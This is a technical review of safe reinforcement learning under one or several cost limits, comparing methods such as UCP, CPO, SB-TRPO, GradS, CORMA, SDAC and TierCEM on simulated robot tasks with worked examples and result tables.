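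| Point, run in a circle, level 2 | 43.1 (5.0) | 41.8 (26.7) | 42.3 (24.2) | 42.8 (5.1) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 3,045 (14.9) | 3,024 (17.3) | 3,024 (17.3) | 3,074 (0.0) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,593 (3.6) | 1,394 (23.5) | 1,656 (17.9) | 1,424 (44.6) |

UCP's advantage is very large when the robot has to push a box and large when it has to reach goals. It is modest at best on the circle tasks, which are also navigation tasks. On the velocity tasks, UCP is usually level with the best baseline, and PPO-Sauté has a slightly higher average on Hopper. But on Swimmer, UCP earns 169, compared with 112 for the best baseline.

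The last column suggests that much of UCP's gain on the navigation tasks comes from its learner rather than from how it treats the limit. The learner predicts the range of possible future rewards and costs instead of just their averages, and on navigation tasks it learns from ten steps of experience at a time. With these two standard techniques, the ordinary Lagrangian method got more reward than UCP on 13 of the 16 navigation tasks. It exceeded the cost limit of 25 on 11 of the 16, though by less than 1.5 on five of those. On three tasks it got more reward than UCP while staying within the limit.

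UCP itself makes staying under the cost limit more reliable. Its average cost on the navigation tasks was between 5.0 and 17.2, well under the limit, while OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 7 of the 16 tasks, with costs as high as 52.7. Given these results and the clip result from CRAX, the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym probably earned so little reward in 2019 partly because their underlying learners were weak, and a limit of 25 does not have to reduce reward to 0.24.

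### What a tighter limit costs

UCP takes the cost limit as an input, so the same trained agent can run under different limits. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report these rewards:

| Task | Limit 0 | Limit 5 | Limit 15 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run in a circle, level 1 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| Car, reach a goal, level 1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| Car, reach a goal, level 2 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
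| Point, press buttons, level 1 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 3,290 | 3,285 | 3,239 | 3,089 |

On the easier goal task, the agent keeps 79% of its reward when the limit drops from 25 to 0, though its average cost of 1.5 slightly exceeds the stricter limit. On the harder version, which has more hazard areas and where vases also carry a cost, it keeps only 28%. In the circle task, tightening the limit reduces reward very little, and the Ant robot even does slightly worse with a looser limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that agents on the velocity tasks tend to speed early in the episode until they use up the permitted cost, then slow down. They suspect that this change of pace disturbs the robot's movement.

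On the goal and button tasks, each unit added to the cost limit raises reward by less than the one before. Tomilin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell much more when they lowered the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they raised the limit from 25 to 35.

For the best possible policies, this pattern follows from the way the limit works. Let $V(d)$ be the highest reward available with a limit of $d$ on average cost. An agent could toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow either the best policy for a limit of 15 or the best policy for a limit of 35. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average reward would be halfway between the two, so

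$$V(25)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(V(15)+V(35)\big),$$

which rearranges to

$$V(25)-V(15)\;\ge\;V(35)-V(25).$$

Tightening the limit by 10 therefore lowers an optimal agent's reward by at least as much as loosening it by 10 would raise it. Real agents are not optimal, and the Ant results show that they need not follow the curve. A designer who tightens the limit should still expect the last few units to reduce reward the most.

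### CPO and a limit of zero

For some hazards, any positive limit is too high. A robot that works next to people, for example, should not be allowed 25 collisions. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and compares its new method with ten baselines from SafePO. A shared limit of zero is equivalent to a separate limit of zero for each hazard, so these results apply directly to both cases.

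When the limit is zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only increase, because costs cannot be negative. The result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value and how fast it rises. When no policy within reach of one update meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. With a limit of zero, CPO can keep taking recovery steps for most of training.

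SB-TRPO asks for only part of the possible improvement. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $c_k^*$ the lowest cost within reach of one update, the new policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big).$$

If the current cost is 40 and one update could lower it to 36, a CPO recovery step targets 36. With $\beta=0.75$, the value used in all the main experiments, SB-TRPO targets 37 or less and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. With $\beta=1$, it behaves like CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with exact updates, any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

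The table gives the share of episodes without any cost, followed by the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task (level 2 for navigation) | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.99; 7.5 | 0.99; 0.96 | 0.86; 7.5 | 0.81; 11 |
| Point, push | 0.79; 0.33 | 0.77; −1.2 | 0.59; −0.29 | 0.78; −0.49 |
| Car, push | 0.71; 0.38 | 0.93; −1.3 | 0.65; −0.13 | 0.89; −0.19 |
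| Point, goal | 0.68; 1.6 | 0.86; −1.3 | 0.47; 1.3 | 0.79; 0.09 |
| Car, goal | 0.66; 1.4 | 0.82; −0.73 | 0.45; 1.2 | 0.75; 0.23 |
| Hopper, speed | 1.00; 860 | 1.00; 880 | 0.58; 510 | 0.60; 72 |
| Swimmer, speed | 0.98; 48 | 0.99; −3.8 | 0.57; 18 | 0.33; 1.3 |

CPO's results have almost reversed since 2019, when it earned high reward with a limit of 25 but was often unsafe. With a limit of zero, it has more cost-free episodes than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, but its reward is negative on five of them. (On the goal tasks, the robot gains reward for moving closer to the goal and loses it for backing away.) Wagner and colleagues also found that most of CPO's updates on the car's circle task were at right angles to the direction that would raise the reward, or pointed away from it. This fits their explanation that CPO spends much of its time in recovery steps.

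SB-TRPO earns a positive reward on every task but is far from solving the zero-cost problem. About a third of its episodes on the two goal tasks include a violation. Its average cost there is 18, well under the usual limit of 25, but the episodes with violations must average more than 50. The baselines might do better with tuning, since they ran with SafePO's default settings. Raising their limit from zero to 15 did not help much. On the velocity and circle tasks they became less safe without earning much more reward, and on the harder tasks they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

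The evidence against CPO at a limit of 25 still comes from the older benchmarks, because neither CRAX nor the UCP comparison includes it. In SafePO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit on 12 navigation tasks. CPO did worse than TRPO-Lagrangian in the library comparison by Ji and colleagues. On four navigation tasks in three libraries, CPO exceeded the limit in all 12 combinations, with costs between 1.10 and 3.65 times the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in four of the 12, and never by more than 29%.

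## Training under two or more separate limits

When each hazard has its own limit, every training update must account for several costs at once, and a change that lowers one cost may raise another. Algorithms combine these requirements in different ways, and on some tasks with three costs, the way they were combined determined whether the robot learned to do anything useful.

### Three simple rules for combining costs

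A *gradient* lists how much a quantity would change if each adjustable number in the policy increased slightly. Real policies have thousands of these numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a robot earns reward by driving in a circle, and its policy has only two settings, the speed and the width of the circle. It has three costs, for leaving a marked area, for driving too fast and for driving too slowly. At the current policy the gradients, in the order (speed, width), are

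$$g_{\text{boundary}}=(3,4),\qquad g_{\text{fast}}=(4,3),\qquad g_{\text{slow}}=(-5,0).$$

Raising the speed therefore increases the first two costs and lowers the third. (The robot takes wide curves faster, so the width affects the cost of speeding too.)

With a Lagrange multiplier for each of $k$ costs, an update moves the policy along

$$\nabla J_r-\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i\,\nabla J_{c_i},$$

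where the weight $w_i$ determines how much of each cost's gradient enters the update. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several existing methods differ mainly in these weights. The plain Lagrangian method adds all the gradients, so every weight is 1. In the example, with each multiplier at 1 and the reward left out, it subtracts $(2,7)$. The robot slows down a little and narrows its circle a lot.

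Another rule picks one cost at random and ignores the rest. Yao and colleagues adapted it from *CRPO* (2020), which uses no multipliers. CRPO raises the reward while every cost is within its limit. When a cost exceeds its limit, CRPO takes a step to lower it, and when several do, it may choose any one of them. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) applied the same idea to tasks with several rewards.

The adapted version of CRPO keeps the multipliers and draws from all the costs, including those already within their limits. If it draws a cost whose multiplier is zero, the update only raises the reward, even if another limit is broken. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the original CRPO.

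The last simple rule always picks the cost that is furthest over its limit. If that is the cost of driving too slowly, the rule subtracts $(-5,0)$ and the robot speeds up, which raises both of the other costs. One of them may then become the worst violation, in which case the next update slows the robot down again.

### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Whether costs get in each other's way depends on the angle between their gradients. Yao and colleagues measure it with the cosine similarity

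$$\operatorname{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\nabla J_{c_i}\cdot\nabla J_{c_j}}{\|\nabla J_{c_i}\|\,\|\nabla J_{c_j}\|},$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two constraints are *redundant* if the similarity is at least some threshold $\kappa$, and *conflicting* if it is at most $-\sigma$. In the example every gradient has length 5. The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 between boundary and speeding, −0.8 between speeding and driving too slowly, and −0.6 between boundary and driving too slowly. With thresholds of $\kappa=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.7$ (also invented), the first pair is redundant, the second conflicts, and the third is neither.

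These labels apply only to the current policy, so two constraints can conflict early in training and stop conflicting later. Yao and colleagues don't regard either relation as harmful in itself, and expect that simply averaging the gradients should eventually lead to the best policy. During training, however, redundant constraints push the policy in the same direction twice, which can make the robot too cautious, while conflicting constraints can trap the policy near its initial behaviour.

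Their method, GradS (short for gradient shaping), filters the costs before each update:

1. Shuffle the costs and keep the first one.
2. Go through the others in order, dropping any cost that is redundant or in conflict with one already kept.
3. Draw one of the kept costs at random.
4. Multiply its gradient by the share of the costs that were kept.

In the example, if the speeding cost comes first, GradS drops the boundary and low-speed gradients and uses the speeding gradient with a weight of 1/3. If the boundary or low-speed cost comes first, GradS drops the speeding gradient and uses one of the other two with a weight of 2/3. The table shows how the three costs change in single updates with a step size of 0.01.

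| Rule | Gradient subtracted | Boundary | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all | (2, 7) | −0.34 | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| Random, boundary drawn | (3, 4) | −0.25 | −0.24 | +0.15 |
| Worst violated, if too slow | (−5, 0) | +0.15 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| GradS, boundary drawn | (2, 2.67) | −0.17 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| GradS, too slow drawn | (−3.33, 0) | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.17 |

In the last row, GradS has dropped the speeding cost, so nothing stops the robot from speeding more. The multiplier for speeding keeps rising as long as its limit is broken, so the speeding cost will have a stronger effect the next time GradS keeps it. Because GradS shuffles the costs, each one comes first in one update out of $k$ on average, and no limit is permanently ignored. Averaged over many updates in the example, though, speeding has a weight of only 1/9, while each of the other costs has 2/9.

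When only two costs conflict, such as the corridor robot's costs near Ana and near Ben, each update leaves out one person's cost. Whether both limits hold then depends on the multipliers balancing out over many updates.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the cost gradient that GradS uses. If $T$ is the number of updates, $\alpha$ the learning rate, $G$ the greatest possible length of a constraint gradient and $L$ a measure of how quickly gradients can change, then

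$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla J_c^{\text{GradS}}\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{J_c(\theta_0)-J_c^*}{T\alpha}+G^2\,\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{dropped}}]+\frac{\alpha G^2L}{2}.$$

The first term shrinks during training, but the second depends on how many constraints GradS drops per update and does not shrink. Once GradS drops an average of one per update, the second term alone equals $G^2$. Ignoring the multipliers, no single gradient could exceed that anyway, so the bound is uninformative. In the example, GradS drops 1.33 per update. Also, a small cost gradient would only mean that small changes to the policy no longer lower the cost, which can happen while the cost is still over its limit.

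Every step in the table raises at least one cost, but a better step exists. If the robot speeds up by 0.01 and narrows its circle by 0.03, the three costs fall by 0.09, 0.05 and 0.05. Conflicting constraints, as defined here, are therefore not necessarily incompatible. For any two costs, some small step lowers both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. (With three or more, there may be no such step even if no two are exactly opposed.)

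GradS can miss such steps because each update uses a single cost, while other methods keep more of the information. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) places GradS in a wider family that includes PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning that removes only the part of a gradient that opposes another. For speeding and low speed, this leaves the gradients $(0,3)$ and $(-1.8,2.4)$. Subtracting both gradients makes the robot faster and its circle narrower, in the same 1-to-3 ratio as the better step. The paper also notes that a related method, PCRPO, guarantees improvement only in a sum of objectives. This guarantee has the same weakness as a merged cost.

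### GradS on tasks with two and three costs

Yao and colleagues tested the four rules on circle tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, with a ball, a car and a drone, and on goal tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with the Point and Car robots. The original tasks have one cost each, so Yao and colleagues defined three: one for crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, one for going too fast, and one for going too slowly. The tasks with two costs leave out the third. Yao and colleagues expected the two speed costs to conflict and the first two costs to be largely redundant, because a fast robot is more likely to leave the area or hit something.

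They score safety by the largest normalised cost, so a score of at most 1 means every limit holds on average. Each result covers five seeds and 20 episodes. On the circle tasks, they combined each rule with Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG, the last two of which also learn from stored experience. The circle rows below average over these four algorithms. The goal rows use only PPO and average over the two robots. Each cell gives the reward and then the largest normalised cost.

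| Task | Costs | Add all | Random | Worst violated | GradS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 2 | 238; 1.03 | 279; 2.21 | 251; 1.16 | 250; 1.10 |
| Car, circle | 2 | 142; 2.05 | 221; 1.76 | 157; 1.01 | 217; 1.11 |
| Drone, circle | 2 | 230; 0.84 | 425; 2.21 | 242; 0.84 | 367; 0.92 |
| Ball, circle | 3 | 164; 1.68 | 696; 2.92 | 99; 1.81 | 293; 0.77 |
| Car, circle | 3 | 22; 2.94 | 213; 1.46 | 5; 2.73 | 197; 0.72 |
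| Point and Car, goal | 2 | 0.9; 1.08 | 24.8; 1.39 | 4.7; 1.30 | 23.7; 0.98 |
| Point and Car, goal | 3 | 2.5; 1.07 | 14.4; 1.81 | 0.1; 1.41 | 10.2; 1.01 |

These averages are recomputed from the individual results, because eight of the averages Yao and colleagues print do not match those results. Most of the differences are small (random choice on the car's three-cost circle task has a printed cost of 1.44 instead of 1.46), but two matter. On the ball's three-cost task, the printed reward for random choice is 504 instead of 696. On the ball's two-cost task, the printed reward for the worst-violated rule is 201 instead of 251, which makes GradS look 50 points better than that rule when the two are level.

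Some results may also contain copying errors. On the car's three-cost goal task, GradS has a reward of 2.22 and adding all gradients has a reward of −2.22, both with a standard deviation of 5.20. On the car's two-cost circle task with SAC, random choice scores 146.39 and the worst-violated rule scores 46.39, again with identical standard deviations.

With three costs, the differences are too large for such errors to explain. Adding all gradients gave the car a reward of only 22 on the circle task, while its largest cost was nearly three times the limit. The car probably hardly moved, since a robot that hardly moves earns almost no reward on this task and also breaks the minimum speed. That would fit the explanation that conflicting gradients trap the robot near its starting behaviour. Random choice kept the robots moving, but they broke their limits. With the car, GradS earned slightly less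 than random choice and kept the largest cost well below its limit. With the ball, it earned less than half as much as random choice, whose largest cost was almost three times the limit.

The drone's results with three costs fit the same pattern, but GradS isn't always far ahead on reward. With PPO, GradS reached a reward of 416 at a cost of 0.97, compared with 257 at 1.54 for adding all gradients. With TRPO, it reached 554 at 1.05, compared with 536 at 2.01.

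With two costs, the case for GradS is weaker. On the circle tasks, adding all gradients met both limits in 7 of the 12 combinations of robot and algorithm, and GradS met them in 5, usually with more reward. GradS did better on the ball's and car's three-cost tasks, where it met all the limits in 6 of 8 combinations and adding all gradients met them in none. PPO was the only algorithm that Yao and colleagues used on all ten tasks. With PPO, GradS met every limit on 6 tasks, adding all gradients on 4, the worst-violated rule on 2 and random choice on 1.

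Adding a third cost to enforce a minimum speed cut the Car robot's reward on the goal task from 30.6 to 2.2, while the Point robot's rose slightly, from 16.7 to 18.1. Some average costs were below 1 even though limits were broken. With TRPO on the car's three-cost circle task, GradS had a largest cost of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.89. The standard deviation could not be that large if every cost were between 0 and 1, so some runs or episodes must have broken a limit.

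### More limits, and more kinds of limit

Yao and colleagues also increased the number of costs on the ball's circle task, with five seeds and ten episodes per seed. GradS performed about the same as the number grew. Neither adding all the gradients nor picking the worst violation produced safe policies, and choosing at random produced policies that earned high reward but broke the limits. The added costs were near copies of the existing ones, with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions, so they hardly changed what the robot was allowed to do. The test therefore shows how well the rules work with near-duplicate costs rather than with more kinds of hazard.

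Repeating a limit can still disturb training. Suppose a designer enters Ana's limit five times by mistake and her cost is 35 over the limit. With the step size of 0.02 from the corridor example, each multiplier rises by 0.70, so the total penalty for being near her rises by 3.5. The copies don't change the best policy, because only the sum of the multipliers matters. But they make the penalty rise and fall five times as fast, so the robot is likely to overshoot.

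GradS would keep one of the five copies and give it a weight of 1/5. The penalty in the next update would be 0.14, less than the 0.70 that a single limit would produce, so GradS replaces an overreaction with a slower response. If four out of five costs are versions of the same boundary, random choice uses the remaining cost in only a fifth of its updates. Yao and colleagues attribute its violations to this imbalance.

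Better evidence on adding a different kind of limit comes from offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything out. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, use the same three types of cost and again score the largest normalised cost. They tested their method and 13 others, including two reduced versions of their own, on circle tasks with a ball, a car and a drone. Each robot had five combinations of limits with two costs and five with three, so every method faced 15 cases of each kind. Counting the cases in which all limits held on average gives:

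| Method | How it handles the limits | Two limits (of 15) | Three limits (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | Predicts the reward attainable under each limit | 15 | 11 |
| CCAC | Trains one policy that takes the limits as input | 15 | 5 |
| CAPS | Switches between policies with different trade-offs | 15 | 4 |
| OASIS | Reshapes the data towards safe episodes | 13 | 1 |
| PDCA | A multiplier for each limit | 9 | 0 |
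| BCQ-Lagrangian | A multiplier for each limit | 7 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | A multiplier for each limit | 1 | 0 |

The three methods with a multiplier for each limit kept both limits in 17 of 45 cases but never kept all three. Some decline was to be expected because a minimum speed conflicts with the other two costs. The cases with three limits may also have been stricter in other ways, and Ni and colleagues had to adapt most of the competing methods from versions built for one limit. Still, success with two limits is poor evidence of success with three, since CCAC and CAPS kept both limits in every case but kept all three in at most a third of cases.

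CORMA learns to predict the recorded actions from the situation, the reward still to be earned and the remaining allowance for each cost, rather than combining cost gradients as GradS does. If the target reward is too high, the robot takes risks to reach it, so CORMA has to choose a realistic one. A separate predictor for each limit estimates the reward attainable while keeping to that limit, and another network weights these estimates.

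Suppose one predictor expects a reward of 80 with a variance of 100, a stricter one expects 50 with a variance of 25, and both have a weight of one half. Multiplying the two bell curves, each raised to its weight, gives an average target of

$$\frac{\tfrac{0.5}{100}\cdot 80+\tfrac{0.5}{25}\cdot 50}{\tfrac{0.5}{100}+\tfrac{0.5}{25}}=56.$$

The target depends mostly on the more certain predictor, but it is still above that predictor's predicted attainable value of 50. The method therefore compromises between the limits and does not guarantee that any of them will be met. With three limits, CORMA's four failures were small, and the largest cost was 1.09.

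In a harder test, Ni and colleagues removed every recorded episode that met all the target limits, so the agent had no complete example to imitate. CORMA met every limit on average on all 12 tasks, nine of which had three limits. Its largest cost was between 0.93 and 0.98. A simpler method that takes all the remaining allowances as inputs earned the same average reward but met every limit on only one task.

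The remaining evidence is thinner. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a version of UCP with a separate multiplier for each of three costs on a goal task. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, used limits of 10 and 25 on two costs, and also trained agents that considered only one of the costs. Those agents are a useful control because a limit tests an algorithm only if the agent would exceed it when it isn't enforced.

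### Starting from a policy that breaks its limits

A policy at the start of training often breaks several limits at once, so a method such as CPO may have to begin with recovery steps. The simplest recovery steps lower one violated cost at a time. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) instead uses gradient integration, which looks for a single step that works for all the violated limits.

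If $g_i$ is the gradient of cost $i$ and $c_i$ the reduction required, the method finds the smallest change $x$ to the policy that satisfies

$$\min_x\;\tfrac12\,x^\top H x\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^\top x\le -c_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the policy's parameters changes its behaviour. If a cost is over its limit, $c_i$ is the excess plus a small margin, capped at the largest reduction one update could achieve for that cost alone. Without this cap, a cost with large gradients could dominate the step. If a cost is comfortably within its limit, $c_i$ is negative, so the cost may rise a little but not use up the margin. If the resulting step is too long for the trust region, the method shortens it without changing its direction.

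For the robot in the circle, suppose $H$ measures the length of the step and each cost must fall by at least 0.05. The smallest step that achieves this is $(0.01,-0.03)$, which is the better step from earlier. Gradient integration finds it even though two of the constraints conflict.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with small enough updates, the method reaches a policy that meets every limit after finitely many steps. The proof assumes that each constraint is a convex function of the policy's parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value. Constraints on neural network policies are not generally convex. Without convexity, the problem above may have no solution, for instance when two costs have exactly opposite gradients and both must fall. The proof also assumes that some policy meets every limit by some margin.

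Kim and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated walking robots, the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie, with three costs and five seeds. A robot incurred one cost when its body tilted by 15 degrees or more, another when its centre of mass dropped too low, and a third when its feet did not touch the ground at the planned times. They counted a violation when any of the three costs was over its limit. Their full algorithm, SDAC, met all the limits in about half as many steps as the next best method (a factor of 1.93 on average). It also had the fewest violations and the highest reward on all three robots.

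Two trust-region methods that lower one cost at a time, CPO and a later variant, met the limits stably but took longer. WCSAC, which uses multipliers, did not keep to the limits and had the lowest reward. SDAC also predicts costs differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient integration. Kim and colleagues isolated it in a separate test by replacing only the recovery step with one that lowers a single cost at a time. With that change, the robot took longer to meet its limits and training was less stable.

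The three costs here impose fewer than three demanding limits. The limit on foot timing is 0.4 per step, and a robot that does not step at all has a cost of only 0.5. Kim and colleagues deliberately set this limit loosely because stepping in time is not essential to safety. The costs for tilting and for a low body are also probably redundant, since a robot that falls over usually incurs both. The results support gradient integration as a way to recover from a bad start, but they provide little evidence about costs that conflict with each other.

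The amount of computation SDAC needs grows with the square of the number of constraints. This was not a major problem with three constraints, when SDAC was the third fastest of four algorithms to train on Mini-Cheetah, but Kim and colleagues expect it to matter more as constraints are added.

### Limits that cannot all be met

All these methods can fail because no policy meets every limit, and a better update would not fix that. Most theoretical results assume that this does not happen. Yao and colleagues assume that a feasible policy exists, and Kim and colleagues assume that one exists with a margin. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions. With high probability, every policy that its algorithms try during learning meets all the limits. This requires knowing in advance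 one policy that stays strictly below every limit, along with its costs. If neither is known, the total violation during learning stays below a constant, but such a policy must still exist.

The ordinary multiplier rule behaves badly when no policy can meet both limits. Suppose the corridor is so narrow that the steps near Ana and the steps near Ben always add up to at least 60, while each limit is 25. The two costs together then exceed their limits by at least 10 in every round, so with a step size of 0.02 the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.2 each time. The multipliers grow without end, and eventually the reward hardly affects the policy. Over many rounds, the rule also tends to split the violation equally, at about 5 steps each, even though nobody chose that split. This happens because if one person's cost stayed further over its limit, that person's multiplier would grow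 faster until the robot moved away from them.

A designer might prefer to rank the limits, so that the less important ones are sacrificed first. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called TierCEM, which plans a robot's next moves by generating many candidate plans and repeatedly improving them. It discards the plans that break the most important constraint, then those that break the next one, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining plan, TierCEM keeps those that break it least and ignores the constraints ranked below it. A plan therefore cannot make up for violating a higher constraint by doing better on a lower one.

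In the first test, a robot has to reach a goal along a lane that runs through a forbidden area, so it must either leave the lane or enter the area. Each method ran with 20 seeds for each ranking of the two constraints, with reaching the goal ranked above both.

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the more important constraint | Broke the less important one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |
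| Meet all constraints first | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal penalties | 40 of 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Penalties tuned to the ranking | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The method that requires both constraints to be met makes the robot stand still, which is safe but doesn't complete the task. With equal penalties, the robot often breaks both constraints when it needed to break only one. Carefully chosen penalties do as well as TierCEM, but Roldan Sanchez and colleagues had to make one penalty 25 times the other and swap them when the ranking changed, whereas TierCEM needs only the new ranking. With TierCEM, the robot also stood still when reaching the goal was ranked last, so the designer has to decide how important the task is compared with each constraint.

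Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found that the ranking had the same effect when a simulated arm had to push a block past a similar obstacle. The approach that meets all constraints first did about as well as TierCEM when the goal was close. As they moved the goal further away, that approach left the block further and further from the goal, while TierCEM kept making progress by giving up the less important constraint.

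TierCEM is a planner and does not train a policy. It can rank whole plans because it predicts each plan's outcome before the robot moves, using an exact simulator or a learned model. It also checks whether each individual plan breaks a constraint, whereas most safe reinforcement learning limits average costs over many episodes. A training method with ranked limits would have to estimate those averages, and an estimate slightly over a high-ranking limit could make it ignore every lower-ranked limit.

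## How much reward each separate limit costs

A designer who cannot make every limit as strict as they would like needs to know how much each one reduces reward. Measuring this with ordinary methods takes many training runs, because a Lagrangian agent is trained for one set of limits and has to be retrained when they change. Testing every combination of four values for each of three limits, with five seeds, would take 320 runs. UCP, a method by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, takes the limits as inputs, so it needs only five runs, one for each seed.

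### A budget in the agent's state

At the start of each episode, UCP receives a *budget*, which limits the cost of that episode alone. The remaining budget is part of the state that the policy receives as input at every step. If the corridor robot starts with a budget of 15 and spends 6 steps too close to Ana, it has 9 left, and the policy can become more careful as the budget shrinks.

Only cost above the budget incurs a penalty. With $R$ for the episode's reward, $C$ for its cost and $b$ for the budget, UCP solves

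$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-b)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

UCP can estimate this excess because its *critic*, the network that predicts future totals, outputs a range of possible costs. Suppose the limit is 15, the robot has already incurred a cost of 6, and the critic predicts a further cost of 2, 6, 10 or 14, all equally likely. The average final cost is 14, which would satisfy a limit on average cost. But the further cost exceeds the remaining 9 by 0, 0, 1 or 5, an average of 1.5, so UCP penalises this behaviour. It would not penalise a route whose further cost is sure to be 8, although the average is the same.

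During training, UCP draws each episode's budget at random from 31 equally spaced values between 0 and 30. Each value has its own multiplier, since a tight budget needs a heavier penalty than a loose one. The number of values strongly affects reward. On the easier goal task with the Car robot and a budget of 5, UCP earned a reward of 30.1 with 31 values and only 0.1 with four.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is one millionth. Without it, the multipliers could only rise, as with any limit of zero, so a penalty that rose too far early in training would stay too high. On the same task at a budget of 0, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero cut the reward from 26.2 to 13.3. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tried discounting the remaining budget, which makes early costs grow as the episode goes on. This version did much worse, with an average cost of 90.4 on the Car's easier circle task at a budget of 25.

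Other methods let designers change several limits after training. For agents that learn from recorded data, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the remaining budget to the state, and it handles several costs with a list of budgets. Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on combinations of three budgets outside the range of its training data. On the drone's circle task, CORMA kept every cost within its budget, while the competing methods broke their limits more as the budgets moved further from that range.

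### One budget for each cost

MC-UCP, the version of UCP for several limits, has a separate budget, cost critic and multiplier for each kind of cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained it on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot, using five seeds, and tested every combination of budgets for 1,000 episodes per seed.

The first task is CarGoal2, the harder goal task. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation lists ten hazard areas and ten vases in random positions. The robot gets a reward for moving closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it. It incurs separate costs for being in a hazard area, touching a vase, and the velocity of vases it has knocked. The table lists the budgets for these costs in that order and gives the reward with a 95% confidence interval.

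| Budgets | Reward | Hazard areas | Vase contact | Vase velocity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 ± 0.57 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 | 4.30 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 ± 1.30 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 7.40 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 ± 1.65 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 | 3.38 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 ± 2.05 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 | 7.53 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 ± 1.60 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 | 19.25 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.24 ± 1.16 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 1.41 | 2.82 |
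| 10, 10, 10 | 10.55 ± 0.32 | 3.41 | 0.40 | 2.84 | 6.26 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 ± 0.42 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 | 12.45 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 16.36 ± 0.68 | 13.72 | 2.19 | 14.25 | 27.85 |

With all three budgets at 0, we can infer that the robot hardly ever reached a goal, because a single arrival would have brought a bonus. The robot still spent 2.66 steps per episode in hazard areas. The agent exceeded every budget of 0 in the table, as any positive cost would.

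On average, the robot stayed below all the larger budgets. With a budget of 25 for hazard areas alone, its average cost was 5.89, and with a budget of 25 for each type of cost, its highest average was 14.25. Some of this gap is necessary because the budget applies to each episode, and a robot that averaged 25 would often exceed it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires don't report how many episodes exceeded each of the separate budgets.

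Budgets of 5 gave more reward than budgets of 0 and also less of every cost. The result at 0 is therefore a failure of training, and it overstates how much reward an agent must give up to meet strict limits. One likely reason is that the agent rarely, if ever, trained with all three budgets at 0. There are 31³ = 29,791 possible combinations, and three million training steps make only 3,000 episodes, so the chance that even one episode started with this combination was about one in ten. The networks had to generalise from nearby combinations, and 0 is at the edge of the range.

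### Two budgets together

The rewards for loosening hazard areas, vase velocity or both, with the contact budget at 0, are:

| | Vase velocity 0 | Vase velocity 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard areas 0 | −0.33 | 6.58 |
| Hazard areas 25 | 2.36 | 13.30 |

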